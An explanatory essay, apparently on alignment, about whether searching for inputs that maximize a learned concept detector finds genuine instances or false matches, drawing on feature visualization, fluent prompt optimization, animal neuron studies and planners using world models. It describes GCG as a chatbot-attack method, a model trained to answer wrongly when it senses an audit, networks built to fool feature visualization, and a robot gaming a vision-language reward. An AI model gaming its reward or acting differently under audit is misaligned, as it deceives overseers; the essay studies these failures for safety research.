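Synthetic images optimized to activate a unit bear some relation to its ordinary behaviour, since seeing them helps people predict that behaviour. Borowski and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*. Participants studied reference images for one unit of InceptionV1, an image network from Google, and then chose which of two new photographs activated it strongly. With regularized synthetic images as references, they were right 82% of the time, against 50% for guessing. With natural photographs that strongly activated the unit, they were right 92% of the time, and they were also faster and more confident.

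In *How Well Do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (2021), a follow-up by many of the same researchers, people judged which of two patches of a photograph would change the unit's activation more if covered. They were right 60% of the time with no reference images, 68% with synthetic ones and 66% to 67% with the alternatives, which included natural photographs. Regularized maxima therefore contain information about a unit, though no more than good photographs do. Neither experiment tested the static that an unregularized search produces.

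Geirhos and colleagues (2023), in *Don't Trust Your Eyes*, showed that a unit's maximum can be completely unrelated to its everyday behaviour. They built networks that handled photographs normally but whose feature visualizations showed whatever picture the researchers chose. To do this, they used a small circuit that responded differently to photographs and to the artificial images that arise during a search. They also found that an unaltered InceptionV1 processed feature visualizations quite differently from natural images. Finally, they proved that, without strong assumptions about the function a network computes, knowing the function's maximum reveals very little about its values elsewhere.

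### From images to text

Text is harder to search than images because a language model reads tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and a token cannot be changed slightly as a pixel can. Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar (2024), in *Fluent Dreaming for Language Models*, solved this by extending Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), an existing method for attacking chatbots. GCG starts with random tokens and uses the gradient to estimate which replacements at each position would raise the activation most. It then makes a set of variants, each with one token replaced, runs the model on all of them, and keeps the best.

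GCG alone tends to produce gibberish, so Thompson and colleagues also rewarded fluency. For a prompt t, their search maximizes

L(t) = f(t) − λ·H(t)

Here f(t) is the unit's activation, and H(t) is the prompt's average cross-entropy, which measures how poorly a language model predicts each token from the tokens before it. They searched with eight values of λ at once and got prompts ranging from fluent and weakly activating to garbled and strongly activating. In the language model Pythia-12B, for instance, as one early neuron's activation rose from 2.6 to 6.7, the prompt's cross-entropy rose from 4.4 to 12. Ordinary text of the same length averages 3.7, with a standard deviation of 1.1.

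One neuron in the model's tenth layer responds to phrases that introduce examples. In ordinary text it responds to "for example" and "i.e." separately, but the search found that combinations such as "i.e. for example" activate it more strongly. The search also found misspellings such as "exmaple". At a normal level of fluency, it reached activations 1 to 1.5 units higher than any that Thompson and colleagues found in 500 million tokens of text. Many unrelated prompts could produce activations up to 5, but those above 5 almost always came from prompts about examples. Thompson and colleagues could not easily find a meaning in even the strongest prompts for another neuron, in the third layer.

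For random directions in the model's activity, which have no particular meaning, unconstrained search produced the strongest matches. But among prompts with a cross-entropy below 6, a scan of 100 million tokens of ordinary text did slightly better than the search, so the search's advantage for these directions came from text that nobody would write.

Graham, Stevinson and colleagues (2025) ran a larger comparison in *ContextBench*, with targets that included 205 latents from sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rebuild a model's activity by combining a few directions from a large set. Each direction, called a latent, ideally stands for one concept. For 95% of the latents, Thompson's method produced a prompt that activated the latent more strongly than the most strongly activating text in a training corpus. GPT-4o did so for only 17% when it was given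 examples and a description of each latent and asked to write a strongly activating prompt. These comparisons counted only prompts with a cross-entropy between 3 and 9, a range Graham and colleagues chose to match human writing. That standard is loose, since 9 is almost five standard deviations above Thompson's average for Pythia.

Some of the prompts that activated a latent most strongly showed that its description was wrong. One latent seemed to respond to recent celebrities, but famous people from the past activated it more. Other prompts were false matches. In a separate task, the search had to rewrite one sentence of a story so that the model would predict that economists would call a healthcare plan "rash" rather than "sound". It produced a nearly meaningless sentence that mentioned shingles, fever and headache, which made "rash" likely in its medical sense.

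ContextBench also contains a result that favours learned detectors. Graham and colleagues trained a model to give wrong answers whenever its prompt suggested that someone was auditing it. A search for prompts that maximized wrong answers never recovered this trigger. They then trained a linear detector on labelled examples of the trigger and searched for prompts that activated the detector. These prompts were much closer to real signs of an audit and nearly always made the model answer incorrectly. Here, maximizing a learned concept found approximately what the researchers meant by it, at least with a fluency term and a modest amount of search.

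### What garbled prompts contain

Language models can find meaning in some prompts that look garbled to people. In *Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs*, Duan, Zhao and colleagues (2025) searched for noisy strings that two language models could translate back into a given passage. They then asked other models questions about the passages. These models answered 80% of the simpler questions correctly from the garbled strings, compared with 98% from the original text and 54% from shuffled words with stray symbols added. The result resembles the finding by Ilyas and colleagues that image patterns that look like noise to people can carry information that several networks use in the same way. However, unlike a search for the highest activation, this search was designed to preserve meaning.

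Melamed, McCabe and Huang (2025) studied the make-up of such strings in *Demystifying optimized prompts in language models*. They used GCG to find prompts that had the same effect on a model's output as a natural prompt, so their results concern matched outputs rather than maximal activation. The optimized prompts relied on tokens that were rare in the training data. Melamed and colleagues suggest that the models may have learned these tokens poorly, which could make the tokens give a stronger signal during the search. A simple classifier using only a few of a model's internal activations could also distinguish optimized prompts from natural ones with high accuracy, despite their similar outputs.

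### The contrary result from ADAPT

*ADAPT* (Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins, 2025) found that unconstrained prompts with higher activation made more sense to people, the reverse of what one would expect. The study used sparse autoencoder latents from Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, and measured each prompt by its activation ratio, which is its activation divided by that of the strongest example in a text corpus.

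Three raters, one of them an author of the paper, judged prompts for 60 latents. Fifty came from the model's last three layers, with a bias towards latents that were hard for GCG. Cardoso and colleagues added ten more with activation ratios above 1. For each latent, the raters read a description and the strongest corpus examples, then saw three prompts in random order: one from plain GCG, one from GCG with a fluency penalty, and one from the new method, ADAPT. They rated each prompt from 1 (no discernible pattern) to 5 (an obvious pattern that matched the examples).

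For plain GCG, activation and rating correlated at 0.645, and nearly all the prompts with ratios above 1 were interpretable. The fluency penalty did not significantly change the ratings. ADAPT, a stronger search method, starts from several promising groups of prompts and mixes GCG's replacements with tokens that the model predicts. It reached higher activations than GCG for 70% of a larger set of 486 latents, and its prompts received clearly better ratings, although it applied a fluency penalty late in the search.

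A plausible reason is that the directions of different latents overlap, so unrelated text can activate a latent weakly, while strong activation usually requires the pattern the latent has learned. A search that gets stuck ends with nonsense and a low score. Thompson's "example" neuron behaved similarly. This is good evidence that unconstrained search does not immediately stray from the concept.

The correlation is weaker evidence about extreme search, because each latent contributed only one plain GCG prompt, so it compares different latents rather than following one latent as its activation rises. For example, the search might fail on one latent, with a ratio of 0.3 and meaningless text, and succeed on another, with a ratio of 1.2 and clear text. These two results would give a positive correlation even if pushing the second latent to a ratio of 3 would turn its text into nonsense. The searches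 were also short, taking about 80 seconds each on a single GPU.

The sample was small, and the raters' agreement was 0.650 on Krippendorff's alpha (where 1 is perfect), just under the common minimum of 0.667 for tentative conclusions. The ratings also measured whether people could recognize a pattern, which is an easier test than whether the text was a true instance of the concept. When Cardoso and colleagues maximized a latent for Marvel films and a latent for words like "bit" together, one result included the phrase "Avengers is bits". The reference is recognizable, but the phrase isn't a sensible remark about a film. A planner maximizing a learned detector for human flourishing could likewise produce something recognizable but defective.

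Two results from November 2026 add to the favourable evidence. Feng (2026), in *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion*, trained a language model to write text that matches a given direction in another model's activity, and its text activated 89% of the sparse autoencoder features held out from training. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, had AI agents describe neurons in words, then used the descriptions to write text that activated the neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens. In those cases, the meaning people could put into words still held beyond the strongest natural examples. But a writer working from a description will rarely try gibberish, so the experiment doesn't rule out that some garbled string would activate the neurons even more strongly.

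### Whether a unit has one meaning

A search may also find a false match because a unit responds to two different concepts and the unwanted one gives the higher score. In 2023 the standard view was that such units are common. Anthropic (2023) called neurons an unnatural unit for human understanding because many respond to unrelated things, and cited a neuron in InceptionV1 that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

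Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire disputed this view in October 2026 in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. Cammarata treats the positive and negative sides of a neuron's activation separately, calling each a pole, and estimates that about 90% of poles in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main function, about 7% have two related functions, and only 2% to 4% remain unexplained. The estimate comes from preliminary audits and depends on the threshold set for weak activations, which tend to add related subjects. For example, a neuron for the Titanic also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Cammarata attributes InceptionV1's confusing neurons mostly to flaws in its architecture, and reports that at least 99% of the neurons in its last layer became easy to interpret after ordinary improvements to the design.

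Tigges and colleagues, also at Goodfire, found that most neurons in a related model have either a single role or one that clearly dominates. They could describe strong activations, which are what a maximizing search looks for, more precisely than weak ones. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, independently found that neurons describe a model's computation as sparsely as sparse autoencoders do. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, objected that larger models need more neurons for each token, though a smaller share of the total. The largest Gemma 3 model needs about twenty times as many as the smallest. Needing more neurons makes a whole model harder to understand, but it does not show that individual neurons have several meanings.

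In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) at Anthropic studied what neurons contribute to a model's output as well as what activates them. In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. One neuron contributes only the name "John", but it does so both when a prompt concerns the author of the fourth Gospel and when it concerns John the Ripper, a password-cracking program. An AI rewarded for activating a neuron like this could maximize the activation with inputs about the wrong subject.

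Single neurons are also fairly crude detectors. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap found that neurons chosen for the purpose generally detect harmful text better than a keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Even a detector with exactly one meaning can respond most strongly to a strange input. For example, the evolved "baseball" image wasn't a baseball, even though it contained nothing from any unrelated category.

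### How image and text maxima compare

In both images and text, the strongest inputs tend to crowd together the cues that distinguish a concept and omit the setting in which those cues normally occur. For example, red stitching appears without a ball, and "i.e." runs straight into "for example". Penalizing unnatural inputs makes the results easier for people to interpret in both media but reduces activation somewhat, although the ratings in ADAPT suggest that text may need the penalty less.

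Without such a penalty, image searches usually produce static, while successful text searches often produce words that plainly belong to the concept. This is partly because an image has many thousands of values that a search can adjust, and changes too small for people to see can add up to a large effect. In a ten-token prompt, every change replaces a whole token, so changes are much easier to notice. Another reason is that many of the latents in these studies stand for particular words or topics. Repeating the right word is a genuine way to activate them, but no equally simple token stands for people living well.

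The text searches have also been much less thorough. When Thompson and colleagues ran their method on the "example" neuron from sixty random starting points, the highest activation in each run ranged from 2.4 to 10.2. Since the results varied this much even on an easy target, the method has probably not found the real maximum for harder ones.

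## What most strongly activates neurons in animal brains

Neuroscientists have run similar searches on living animals. They can't calculate a gradient through a real brain, so they either change images by trial and error while recording a neuron, or use a computer model of the neuron to find images that should strongly activate it and then show them to the animal. These experiments are relevant to a brain-like design because the neurons, like a concept detector, have learned much of what they respond to.

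### Images computed or evolved for single neurons

Visual signals pass through a series of areas in the cortex. The first is the primary visual cortex, or V1, where neurons respond to small local patterns. V4 is in the middle of the series in monkeys, and the inferotemporal cortex is at the end. Many neurons in the inferotemporal cortex respond to faces, bodies or places.

Walker, Sinz and colleagues (2019), in *Inception loops discover what excites neurons most using deep predictive models*, studied V1 in five awake mice. They recorded over 2,000 neurons in each mouse while it saw 5,000 natural images, and trained a network to predict the responses. They then used feature visualization on this network to compute the image that should most excite each of 150 neurons per mouse. Over the next few days, they showed the mice these images and recorded from the same neurons. The computed images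 had sharp corners, checkerboards and curved strokes, and they excited the neurons more than the best simple striped patches did, although textbook models predict that V1 neurons respond best to such patches.

In one mouse, Walker and colleagues also searched 5,000 new photographs for the patch that most excited each neuron. Of the 150 neurons, 114 responded more strongly to the computed image than to the best patch. The difference was statistically significant for 52 of them, while 11 other neurons responded significantly more to the patch. The computed image and the best patch looked very similar. So at this early stage of vision, the image that most excites a neuron is close to something that occurs in ordinary scenes, though rarely. In the model, an average of only two of the 5,000 patches reached three quarters of the computed image's activation.

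Bashivan, Kar and DiCarlo (2019) ran a comparable experiment in V4. Three macaques saw 640 grey pictures of objects such as cars, faces and fruit on random backgrounds, according to *How well do models of visual cortex generalize*, a later analysis of the recordings. The researchers modelled each recording site using the internal activity of an image network, then computed images to excite that site. MIT News' *Putting vision models to the test* reports that these images did not resemble natural objects and produced about 40% more activity than natural images. It does not specify whether the comparison is with the average natural image or the best one. The models were nearly 90% accurate at predicting responses to natural images but only about 54% accurate for the synthetic ones, which were out of distribution for them.

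Ponce, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *Evolving Images for Visual Neurons Using a Deep Generative Network*, searched for pictures that strongly activate a neuron, without using a model of that neuron. They made the pictures with a network trained on over a million photographs, which turns a list of 4,096 numbers into a picture. The search began with 40 random textures. A monkey looked at each picture for a tenth of a second while the researchers counted the neuron's spikes, the electrical pulses by which it signals. A program kept the ten lists whose pictures produced the most spikes and made 30 new lists by mixing and mutating the old ones. This process was repeated for up to 250 generations, or about 7,500 different pictures.

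They ran 46 of these experiments on the inferotemporal cortex of six monkeys, and the response to the synthetic pictures rose significantly in 45. The strongest response to a synthetic picture was significantly higher than the strongest response to a natural one in 24 experiments, and significantly lower in one. In the other 21, the difference was not significant, even though there were at most a few thousand natural pictures.

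Of the ten natural pictures that most excited one neuron, five showed a monkey's head and torso. The picture evolved to excite this neuron showed a brown object topped by a smaller pink or brown area with dark spots, and repeating the search on other days produced similar pictures. For anyone using the neuron as a monkey detector, the evolved picture would be a false positive. But the neuron may represent a combination of shapes and colours that monkeys usually have, rather than monkeys themselves.

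### Peaks and families of images

Ponce and colleagues suggested that the evolved pictures may be more extreme in the features a neuron responds to than anything the animal would normally see. Similarly, the linear detector's output keeps rising beyond its training examples, although a real neuron's response appears to stop increasing at some point.

Wang and Ponce (2026), in *Neuronal tuning aligns dynamically with object and texture manifolds*, took the picture at the end of a search and changed it step by step in 10 to 20 directions. Where the search had raised the neuron's firing strongly, 52% of the directions that affected the response gave a bell-shaped curve, which falls on both sides of a peak, and 12% gave a ramp that kept rising. After weaker searches, 25% gave bells and 36% gave ramps. A successful search therefore tends to end near a peak, where exaggerating the picture further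 would usually reduce the response. This limits how far such a search can run, but the picture at the peak may still be unusual.

Wang and Ponce also ran two simultaneous searches for each neuron, one with a generator that tends to produce textures without whole objects and one with a generator that produces realistic objects. At one site in the posterior inferotemporal cortex, the first search ended with a brown curved surface and the second with a bird-like creature on grass, whose neck had a similar curve. Both pictures excited the site about equally. The two generators reached similar activation on average across this area, but the texture generator reached higher activation in V1 and V4. It also did so in artificial networks, even for units in the final layer, which identifies objects.

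Realistic pictures could therefore activate neurons in the higher visual area as strongly as unrealistic ones, which is more encouraging than the results from artificial networks. But if a bird and a brown surface score the same, a search for the highest score will not favour the bird.

A neuron may also respond most strongly to a family of images rather than a single one. *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields* describes sets of varied images that all strongly activate a mouse neuron. Randomly altered versions of the neuron's best image produced only about 55% as much activity as these varied images, even though they were closer to the best image. Similarity to the best image therefore poorly predicts how strongly a neuron will respond.

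### Eggs, beaks and innate triggers

Older evidence comes from animal behaviour. A supernormal stimulus is an exaggerated object that an animal responds to more strongly than to the real thing. The biologist Nikolaas Tinbergen found that some birds would rather sit on giant, bright blue plaster eggs than on their own.

Herring gull chicks peck at the red patch on their parent's yellow beak. Tinbergen made a long red rod with three white rings at the end. It received 26% more pecks than a realistic plaster model of a gull's head, according to the Peninsula Clarion, an Alaskan newspaper. The rod exaggerates a few cues that distinguish a beak and leaves out the rest of the gull, much as the evolved "baseball" image had stitching but no ball.

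Tinbergen's account of the gull work calls for some caution. The biologist Carel ten Cate compared it with the original data and documented how the account changed over the years, and an abstract reproduced by Machteld (2013) mentions the possible role of a researcher's expectations. Also, not every candidate for a supernormal stimulus works. In *Supernormal Stimulus Begging Calls of Brood‐Parasitic Nestlings Depress the Parental Care*, researchers played the begging calls of cuckoo chicks to barn swallows, expecting the parents to bring more food. The parents did not bring more, and the males brought less.

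These responses are also largely innate. A newly hatched chick pecks at many kinds of object before it has learned what a parent looks like, and experience then quickly refines the response. In Byrnes's division of the brain, an innate trigger would belong to the Steering Subsystem, while a concept such as flourishing would be learned from many examples. An innate trigger can be crude and still work, because a chick in a nest rarely sees anything long, thin and red except a beak. A learned concept can draw on many more cues, so a rod-like object should be less likely to satisfy them all.

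The monkey experiments are closer to the AI scenario because experience shaped at least some of the neurons. The synthetic picture evolved to activate one site looked somewhat like a member of the laboratory staff in a protective mask and gown, which monkeys could not have been born to recognize. This was also one of the few sites where natural photographs, in this case of a person who visited the animals every day, produced slightly stronger responses than the synthetic pictures.

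### Small changes that alter human judgement

People label the examples a concept detector learns from, so it matters whether their judgement has similar faults. Adversarial examples that fool ordinary image networks usually have little effect on people. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* found that people's agreement with networks about such images fell to near chance once the researchers controlled for details such as which answers people could choose from. In contrast, *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) found that subtle adversarial changes do influence people.

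The effect can be large when the changes come from a different kind of network. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, altered photographs of animals using networks whose training had included adversarial examples. They showed each photograph to people for a fifth of a second and asked which of nine categories it belonged to. They measured the size of a change as the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all 150,528 colour values, and capped it at 30. On the usual scale from 0 to 1, this limit allows a typical change of about 30/√150,528 ≈ 0.08 per value.

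At that limit, about 90% of people's answers no longer matched the original category. When the researchers aimed for a particular category, people chose it 60% of the time, compared with about 11% by chance. Changes of the same size designed with an ordinary network had almost no effect. The results varied little when the pictures were shown for between 0.1 and 0.8 seconds. People were still somewhat more robust than the networks, typically needing a change about twice as large for the same effect.

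*Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs* (2025) used an image generator to make natural-looking pictures near the boundary between two of a network's categories. These influenced both networks and people, though people differed in how they judged the pictures.

These people may have been describing the picture accurately, because a dog photograph altered until it looks like a cat contains cat-like features. The experiments do show that human categories are closer together than people had noticed, and that training can make a network's errors more like human ones. A picture that such a network misclassifies might also fool people, which would make the false match harder for them to catch.

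Metamers are different inputs that a system processes as equivalent. Researchers can construct them for a network by searching for an image that produces the same internal activity as a given photograph. *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks* (Feather, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) used them to show that artificial and biological networks are insensitive to different changes in their inputs. Two images that a network treats as the same may therefore look different to a person. A concept detector that reads the matched activity scores a metamer no higher than the original photograph, so a false match doesn't need an unusually high score.

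### From one neuron to a concept spread over many

Wang and Ponce note that a single visual neuron may respond strongly to a centipede, a truck and a bridge. Such a neuron would be a poor concept detector on its own. A concept detector would combine the activity of many neurons, and maximizing its output is a different task from maximizing the activity of one neuron.

Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues (2025), in *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations*, attempted this with small groups of recording sites in the inferotemporal cortex of three monkeys. Each site picked up several neurons, and a group typically had ten sites. The researchers chose a direction u, meaning a pattern of increases across the sites, and used a network model f to find a change δ to a photograph x that would make

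(f(x + δ) − f(x))·u

as large as possible while keeping other changes in the group's activity small. This quantity is the rise in the output of a linear detector whose weights are u.

The altered photographs looked almost the same as the originals. In one test that targeted a single site, its activity ranged from 54 to 294 spikes per second for the original photographs and averaged 514 for the altered ones. For patterns across several sites, the average shift was 2.7 times the normal standard deviation, and the side effects within the group were a little over a third as large. A detector that read only these sites would usually register a much stronger match for the altered photograph than the original, though a person would see almost no change. Gaziv and colleagues infer that many different states of this brain area may correspond to much the same perception, but they did not test what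 the monkeys perceived.

The model also overestimated how large and how precise the intended shifts in neural activity would be. The optimizer's curse would produce this kind of overestimate, since the search selected changes for their predicted effect. Gaziv and colleagues point to differences between individual animals, flaws in the network as a model of vision, and errors in matching its units to the recorded sites.

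Ten sites are a tiny sample of an area with roughly 10 million neurons, whose activity probably varies in at least 1,000 independent ways. The researchers used their model to search for a change with no side effects on the other recorded sites and found none. A detector that read thousands of neurons might be harder to drive without changing what the animal perceives, because it would measure activity that is a side effect for a small detector.

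Ponce and colleagues found some support for this when they guided a search by the average activity of up to 32 sites. In the three monkeys tested, activity rose at 61%, 93% and 99.5% of the individual sites. Where the sites responded to similar natural images, the evolved pictures shared features with those evolved for single sites. In one monkey, for example, they contained shapes typical of photographs of macaques and terriers. Averaging over related neurons kept the search near their shared subject but didn't produce a realistic photograph of it.

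All of these neurons help an animal see, whereas the detector in Byrnes's proposal would determine what the AI wants. *Understanding Human Amygdala Function with Artificial Neural Networks* comes closer to motivation, because it evolved images to excite computer models of the human amygdala, a brain region involved in processing emotions. That search maximized the models' predictions, and the V4 and inferotemporal experiments suggest that such predictions will be less accurate for synthetic images than for natural ones.

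## How a planner searching its own world model reaches false matches

The experiments so far searched for images or texts and measured how a network or an animal's neurons responded. The planner in a brain-like AI would search its own world model instead. It would predict the results of a plan and keep the plan if the concept detector responded strongly to that prediction, so it could settle on a false match before acting in the world.

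### One planning cycle

Suppose that the flourishing detector is the AI's only source of valence and that the AI is deciding how to help a small town. Its current plan is to repair the roads, which scores 0.50. With invented numbers, the next cycle might run like this:

1. The planner proposes a different thought, opening a clinic.
2. The world model fills in the consequences. People no longer travel far for treatment, some recover sooner, and the town needs more nurses.
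3. The detector reads the activity that this imagined scene causes in the world model and outputs 0.55.
4. The valence rises from 0.50 to 0.55, so the clinic becomes the current plan. At 0.40, the thought would have disappeared and the roads would have come back to mind.
5. The clinic leads to follow-up thoughts, such as adding a pharmacy, and each of these goes through the same steps.

Byrnes thinks brains have to compare such plans one after another. A plan to go to the gym and a plan to go to a café are different patterns across much the same neurons, so a person can't have both in mind at once. He points to recordings from the rat hippocampus, a brain region involved in navigation, that show a rat at a fork in a maze imagining one route and then the other.

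Adding a pharmacy is a small improvement to a plan the AI already has. A planner that made only small improvements would stop at the nearest local maximum, but this planner can also jump to an unrelated idea, and its jumps get better with practice. In Byrnes's model, reinforcement gradually trains the Thought Generator to propose thoughts with high valence, so if an odd kind of plan once scored well, it will propose similar plans more often.

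The number of plans an experienced AI considers therefore understates how hard it has searched. Suppose that practice has taught it to propose only plans that would once have ranked in the top 1% of its proposals. The best of 100 such plans is then about as extreme as the best of 10,000 from a beginner. In the earlier worked example, where one plan in 10,000 was a false match, that difference raises the chance that a false match wins from 0.5% to 35%.

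### Searching thoughts instead of pixels

Feature visualization can change every pixel independently, and the network has to process whatever image results. A planner has less freedom because it can only search over what its world model can represent. Its plans must also start from the AI's actual situation and use only actions the AI could take.

These limits should rule out the equivalent of coloured static. The world model favours combinations that make sense together, roughly as regularizers do in feature visualization. Any remaining false matches are likely to be coherent situations that a person could describe in a sentence, like the endless game of The Sims. That makes them easier for people to recognize, but also more dangerous, since an AI can carry out a coherent plan.

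World models are useful for invention because they can combine familiar parts into coherent scenes that nobody has witnessed. In *Plan for mediocre alignment of brain-like [model-based RL] AGI*, Byrnes accepts that the associations that make up "human flourishing" may no longer hold together when the AI considers such scenes. Health, friendship, freedom and the presence of real people usually occur together in the training videos, but a new plan might include only three of them, and the detector will still output a number. Byrnes's plan has no way to control how the AI resolves such cases.

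The planner also searches the same space of internal activity that the detector reads. An image search can affect a unit deep in a network only by changing pixels, and some patterns of internal activity may not correspond to any image. A planner can produce activity by imagination alone. In Byrnes's proposal, the engineers train the detector on the AI's activity as it watches videos. Imagining an event may produce slightly different activity from watching it, so a detector that judges watched scenes accurately could be less reliable on imagined ones.

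### Wrong forecasts and wrong judgements

A plan can score too highly because the AI is wrong about what will happen, or because the detector is wrong about how good it would be. Let ẑ(p) be the world model's activity when the AI imagines the result of plan p, and z(p) its activity when the AI later observes the actual result. The detector's output is f, and V(p) is how well people would say the result fits the concept, on the same scale. The amount by which the detector overrates the plan is then

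f(ẑ(p)) − V(p) = [f(ẑ(p)) − f(z(p))] + [f(z(p)) − V(p)]

The difference in the first pair of brackets is world-model error, and the difference in the second is detector error.

Suppose the AI imagines a clinic that scores 0.90, but no nurses apply for jobs and the result scores 0.40, which people agree is about right. The whole error of 0.50 comes from the world model, and the AI can see it because the observed score is lower than the one it expected. Now suppose the AI replaces people with a game, which scores 0.72 both in imagination and when the AI observes it. People would have given it 0. This error is larger, but the AI can't detect it by comparing the two scores, because they match.

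Experience can therefore correct a world model, which learns from its prediction errors. An AI that expected a busy clinic and found an empty one will forecast better next time. The same experience can't correct a frozen detector, because the AI never observes V(p). Someone would have to tell the AI that the game was worthless, and then the engineers would have to change the detector.

Experience is also an imperfect remedy for bad forecasts. The most important feedback on a 20-year plan arrives after 20 years, and some mistakes are irreversible. Better forecasting can even make detector errors more dangerous, because an accurate world model would let the planner bring about strange futures that its detector scores highly and that it might fail to reach with a poor model.

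### Planners that exploit a learned world model

Robotics provides good evidence about wrong forecasts. *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (Agrawal, Kalra and colleagues, 2025) studies planners that search for actions inside a learned world model. An image network first turns a camera picture into a latent state, a list of numbers that summarizes the scene. The world model then predicts how each action will change this state. It learned this from recorded trajectories, one step at a time.

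To plan, the AI looks for a sequence of actions a whose predicted final state ẑ is as close as possible to the latent state of a goal picture. It minimizes

L(a) = ‖ẑ(a) − z_goal‖²

Agrawal and colleagues compared two search methods. Gradient search starts with random actions and adjusts them step by step to reduce L(a), much as feature visualization adjusts pixels. The cross-entropy method samples 300 random action sequences, predicts their results with the world model, keeps the 30 with the lowest L(a), and draws the next 300 from a normal distribution fitted to those 30. Over 30 rounds, it evaluates 9,000 sequences. In the simulated tasks, each sequence had five actions, and the planner carried out only the first before planning again.

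To detect exploitation, they ran the chosen actions in an accurate simulator and measured the true distance to the goal. They define the model-simulator gap as the true distance minus the predicted distance. If the detector's score is minus the distance, this gap equals the world-model error f(ẑ) − f(z). On 50 new maze problems, gradient search steadily reduced the predicted distance but not the true distance, so the gap grew as the search continued. Sampling produced almost no gap.

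Gradient search also did worse on the tasks themselves. The first four rows below give success rates over 50 trials, and the last two give a similarity score out of 100.

| Task | Goal | Gradient search | Sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| PushT | Push a T-shaped block to a target position | 76% | 92% |
| PointMaze | Steer a ball through a maze | 68% | 92% |
| Wall | Go through a door into another room | 80% | 82% |
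| Reacher | Move a two-jointed arm to a target | 42% | 66% |
| Rope | Push a rope into a target shape | 18 | 39 |
| Granular | Push about 100 particles into a target arrangement | 74 | 80 |

The difference on Wall amounts to a single trial, but the differences on PointMaze and Reacher are large.

Agrawal and colleagues suggest two reasons. The first is that gradient search can move smoothly into latent states that never occurred in training, where the world model's predictions are poor. Each predicted state is the starting point for the next prediction, so errors build up. If every step multiplied the error by 1.5, for example, an error of 0.1 after the first action would exceed 0.5 after the fifth. The second is that L(a) has a jagged surface with many local minima, some of which are plans that would not work.

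Their results support the second explanation more than the first. Training the world model on small changes to states and actions, chosen to make its predictions as bad as possible, smoothed the surface and narrowed the gap. Gradient search then solved 98% of the mazes and 76% of the Reacher problems. Retraining the model on what happened when the simulator carried out the planner's proposals did not narrow the gap, even though it gave the model examples of the unfamiliar states.

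The problem predates these experiments. Image researchers had described adversarial examples by 2014, and a world model that computes gradients with respect to actions can be searched in the same way. Agrawal and colleagues cite two 2024 papers, one by Schiewer and colleagues and one by Jackson and colleagues, on action sequences that exploit a model's inaccuracies. They also credit Nagabandi and colleagues (2018) with a partial remedy, trying many random sequences with added noise. Zhou and colleagues, who built the world model used in these experiments, had already noticed that gradient search on it often did worse than sampling.

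Sampling is probably the better analogy for a brain-like planner, which tries whole thoughts, keeps the good ones and learns to propose more like them, so sampling's advantage in these results is encouraging. A likely reason for it is that random sequences rarely land on a very narrow peak, and peaks caused by quirks of the model are often narrow. But this would protect an AI only from narrow false matches. If almost any version of a Sims-like future scored well, the peak would be broad, and sampling could find it easily.

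Engineers also have reason to avoid sampling, which becomes inefficient when each action has many parts. In a task of planning a person's movements with 48 numbers per action, sampling did worse than gradient search over the longest horizon. After the adversarial training, gradient search matched or beat sampling on most of the simulated tasks in about a tenth of the time.

These experiments reveal little about detector error. Each goal was a reachable state, and reaching it exactly gives a distance of zero, so no strange future could score better as a false match. The planner could still miss a goal it expected to reach. To study detector error, researchers need a reward that depends on a learned judgement.

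### Vision-language models as judges

A vision-language model is a network trained on images and text that can answer questions about a picture or video. Roboticists have begun to use these models as rewards, because asking one whether a robot has put a can in its place is easier than writing a program to check. The model then acts as a concept detector for success at the task.

In *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated robot arm to assemble a nut, using only a vision-language model's yes-or-no labels on video as the reward. The predicted reward rose during training, but in five runs the robot never completed the task. The model often labeled an attempt successful too early, for example when the arm had only picked up the nut, and the robot learned to collect these labels.

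Better forecasting would not have fixed this detector error, because the robot really did pick up the nut and the judge really did approve. An arm holding a nut is an ordinary sight in this task, so the detector was already wrong in the familiar range, where a well-trained flourishing detector would match people's judgments. The experiment shows that optimization will find a detector's errors, but it leaves open whether a detector that made no errors in ordinary situations would still make them in extreme ones.

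Gumbsch and colleagues reduced the false positives by rewriting the question. They collected a few demonstrations, labelled the moments at which the task was complete, and had another vision-language model propose better instructions for the judge. They ranked the instructions by

O = TNR + 0.01 × TPR

where TNR is the share of failures that the judge correctly rejects and TPR is the share of successes that it correctly accepts. The tiny weight makes a false positive far more costly than a missed success. It also means that an instruction that leads the judge to reject everything scores 1.00, when a perfect one scores 1.01. They therefore ran the procedure several times from different starting points and kept the best instruction. The resulting rewards taught robots better than those of other vision-language judges across a range of simulated tasks, and they enabled a real robot to learn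 to put a lid on a pot.

*VLAW* (2026), which trains a robot's policy and its world model together, reports a similar problem and a simpler fix. Its vision-language judge labelled too many failed trials as successes when it gave a plain yes or no. In a sample of 40 trials labelled by people, false positives fell substantially when a trial counted as successful only if the judge gave "yes" a probability above 0.8. A higher threshold removes cases where the judge gives "yes" only a moderate probability, but it would not remove false matches that score near the maximum, which a thorough search would select.

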